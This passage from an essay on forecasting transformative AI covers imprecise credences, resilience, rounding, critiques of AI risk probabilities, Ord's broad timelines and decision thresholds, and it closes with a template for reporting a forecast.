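Taking both bets guarantees $5, so nobody who cares only about money should turn both down. Someone with a probability of 45% expects to gain $3.75 from A and $1.25 from B, and takes both. For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Because each range includes both losses and gains, this person might refuse A, then B, and miss the guaranteed $5.

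They could avoid this by betting as if their credence were the midpoint, 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence can't fix a credence at exactly 45%, it is odd for the same evidence to fix the price of a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument doesn't rule out one rule, which is to think ahead and always pick the option with the best worst-case expected value. Someone following this rule who took A would also take B, because the pair guarantees $5. If they refused A, they would refuse B too and end up with nothing. They can foresee this, so they take A. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational choice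 are too strong anyway. A single number therefore isn't strictly necessary for consistent choices, but it is the easiest way to make them.

Ranges are also hard to score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. In a simplified version, that person tosses a coin to choose which end of the range to act on, and the forecaster gets a Brier score for that end. A forecaster who uses the same end to calculate their expected score does best by reporting both ends honestly. But the two have to agree on the procedure beforehand, which is impossible for a forecast published to strangers.

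If a range is too wide, evidence can't change it. Evidence that triples the odds moves a range of 25–50% to 50–75%, but it leaves a range of 0–100% where it is. Anyone who uses a range therefore has to rule out the extremes, and a lower end of exactly 25% is no easier to justify than a credence of exactly 45%.

### Resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) suggests keeping the precise number and adding its resilience, which is how little it would change with more thought or evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. Laplace's rule gives both a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads on its next toss, the rule gives 50.5% for the first and 67% for the second.

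Suppose Ana and Ben both say 45% for TAI before 2040. Ana has worked on the question for months and expects another week of work to move her to either 42% or 48%, with equal chances. Ben is guessing, and thinks a week of work would move him to either 15% or 75%. Both should pay the same price for a bet today, but only Ben has a good reason to do the work before deciding.

Imagine a project that costs 50 units and returns 100 if TAI arrives before 2040. At 45% it loses five units on average, so Ana and Ben would both decline it now. Ana would still decline it at 48%. Ben would accept it at 75% and expect to gain 25 units. He has an even chance of reaching 75%, so the week's work is worth 12.5 units to him and nothing to Ana.

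Resilience is easy to confuse with the range of possible arrival dates. Ana's 45% is steady, but her 10–90% range for the date could still cover fifty years. A statement of resilience needs a limit on time or effort, because every forecast about 2040 will eventually move to 0% or 100%. Lewis gives examples such as "12%, but another five hours would probably move me by six points", or a range for what the median superforecaster would say. The forecaster can check the first by spending another five hours on the question. People who defer to each other are likely to overstate their resilience, since they count the same evidence more than once.

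Lewis also argues against rounding. In two studies, sorting forecasts into seven bins made everyone's Brier scores significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only superforecasters, but Lewis thinks other people lose a little accuracy too, though not enough to detect. Someone who believes 45% and reports 40% or 50% worsens their expected Brier score for that forecast by only 0.0025, or about 1%.

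Rounding does more damage in the middle of a calculation than at the end. Rounding 12% to 10% puts an error of one sixth into everything calculated from it, and rounding the 3.4% base rate to 5% raises its odds by half. It is better to keep the digits until the end, then round to suit the audience.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your best guess for rolling a star might be 1/3. What Lohn calls Belief is 1/6, because only one of the six sides definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too.

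By the same method, a 45% forecast for TAI could mean 45% certainty that it will arrive in time and 55% that it won't. It could also mean 9% certainty that it will, 11% that it won't, and 80% ignorance, which makes Belief 9% and Plausibility 89%. Reporting both figures shows clearly how little the forecaster knows, but many readers would take the 89% for a probability. It is probably more useful to ask forecasters, as Lohn recommends, how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

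### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* against giving governments any probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and they argued that extinction forecasts have none of these. TAI forecasts are in a somewhat better position.

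The complaint about past cases applies almost fully to the base rate, which ranged from about 1% to 15.5% depending on the first-trial probability. On theory, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where physics and thousands of small impacts let us estimate how likely large ones are. They call the assumptions behind brain-based estimates of how much computing power AI needs far more tenuous. Timelines models now rely more on measured trends, though mostly trends in coding and AI research.

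Their argument about track records mainly concerns very small probabilities. They compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. So no track record can show whether someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should have said one in a million. A forecaster who says 45% when 20% would be right is making a much larger error, and a habit of such errors would show up within a few hundred independent questions.

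Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones, and that skill at forecasting earlier ones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. They worry about how the milestones are defined. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question was about exam performance, which they thought meant little for policy. TAI has the opposite problem, since its definition matters a great deal for policy but judging whether anything has met it is hard.

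They also argue that a government can't limit people's freedom because of a number that nobody can explain. I agree, but how much explanation is needed depends on the policy. A ban on releasing open models needs a much stronger public case than a plan to prepare for higher unemployment.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who was working at Metaculus, replied that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can be used alongside scenarios. Englander, commenting on the original essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The same reasoning applies to dates. A pension fund commits the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy if it refuses to estimate when TAI will arrive and then plans for thirty ordinary years.

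### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines. His milestone is, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He gives it about a one in five chance of happening in the next five years.

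His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. To hold a narrow range, you have to think your equally informed peers are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. The experts' own forecasts are also wide. In a 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80% interval covered at least fifty years. Those estimates are old, and some of the disagreement comes from forecasters using different milestones, but even Kokotajlo's forecast of early arrival had a long tail when Ord wrote. Evidence like METR's November report can shift a wide distribution earlier without narrowing it.

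Ord warns that a government minister can't use wide uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until TAI is almost here. Ord therefore wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival.

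But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, so a one in five chance that TAI comes first still leaves it 80% of its expected value. The leading companies, governments and technologies may also be different by 2035, which is a reason not to tailor everything to today's.

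One commenter agreed that forecasts should be wide, but thought most people should still concentrate on the next few years. The commenter put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. That milestone probably comes before Ord's, so the two disagree less than they appear to. The commenter also argued that work aimed at early arrival does more good, because few people are doing it, the risks are greater, and a familiar world is easier to plan for. Such work also tends to stay useful if TAI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if TAI comes early.

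Suppose a quick project is worth 3 units if TAI arrives within five years and 0.5 if it doesn't. A slow project is worth nothing if TAI arrives within five years and 2 units otherwise:

| Chance of TAI within five years | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.0 |

Here the choice depends on the probability. But if the slow project were worth only 1 unit, the quick one would be better even at 20%. So Ord and the commenter could give different advice even if they agreed on every date.

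### How much precision a decision needs

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion on retraining schemes that will save $20 billion if TAI arrives before 2040 and nothing otherwise. The schemes are worthwhile if the probability of TAI by then is above 2/20, or 10%. Someone who puts it at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the schemes, and don't need to settle their disagreement first.

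If the schemes cost $8 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. The running example's 45% then favors going ahead, while the 25% from equal weights is too low. Because the decision now depends on the weights, it is worth spending more time on them, or looking for a cheaper version that the government can expand later.

Some decisions depend on the probability of TAI within the next few years, which neither the probability before 2040 nor the median tells you. Two researchers could each give 45% to TAI before 2040 and have the same median, while one gives 30% to TAI by the end of 2032 and the other gives 5%. Suppose each can start either a six-year project that is worth 10 units if it finishes before TAI and nothing otherwise, or a one-year project that is worth 8 units in any case. The six-year project is worth 7 units in expectation to the researcher who says 30% and 9.5 to the one who says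 5%, so the first should choose the one-year project and the second should choose the six-year project.

### A reporting template

Here is a template for reporting a forecast, filled in for the running example:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Date of the forecast | 31 December 2026, using forecasts from spring and August |
| Milestone | TAI, meaning that AI is changing the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, as judged by a panel of economic historians |
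| Window | Up to the end of 2039 |
| Conditions | None, so the forecast allows for pauses, wars and other interruptions |
| Personal probability | 45% |
| Median and 10–90% range | Early 2042, with a range from spring 2029 to about 2077 |
| Model output | Nearly 90%, or 80% after correction for model error |
| Reason for the gap | The survey gives 20% and the base rate 3.4%, and the model forecasts automated coding rather than TAI |
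| Main sources deferred to | The AI Futures Model with Halstead's inputs, the LEAP survey, and Davidson's base rates |
| Resilience | Another month of work could easily move the number by 15 points |
| What would change it | By the end of 2027, an outside finding that AI has tripled a leading company's pace of progress (to 69%), or revenue growth below 50% a year at the leading AI companies (to 21%) |

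The dates in the table assume a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year, because the example fixed only one point on the curve. The later end of the range depends heavily on that assumption. The earlier curve, which assumed TAI was equally likely to be easy or hard to build, gave almost the same probability before 2040 (43%) but doesn't reach 90% until 2187. A forecaster who hasn't thought about the distant tail should say so, or give only the 10% date and the median.

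The first row shows that the number leaves out METR's November report. The row on conditions shows another weakness, which is that the example uses Halstead's forecast without a correction for a possible slowdown.

In conversation, one sentence is usually enough, such as "I'd say about 45% by the end of 2039, based mostly on one model and one survey, but a month's work could easily move that by 15 points."
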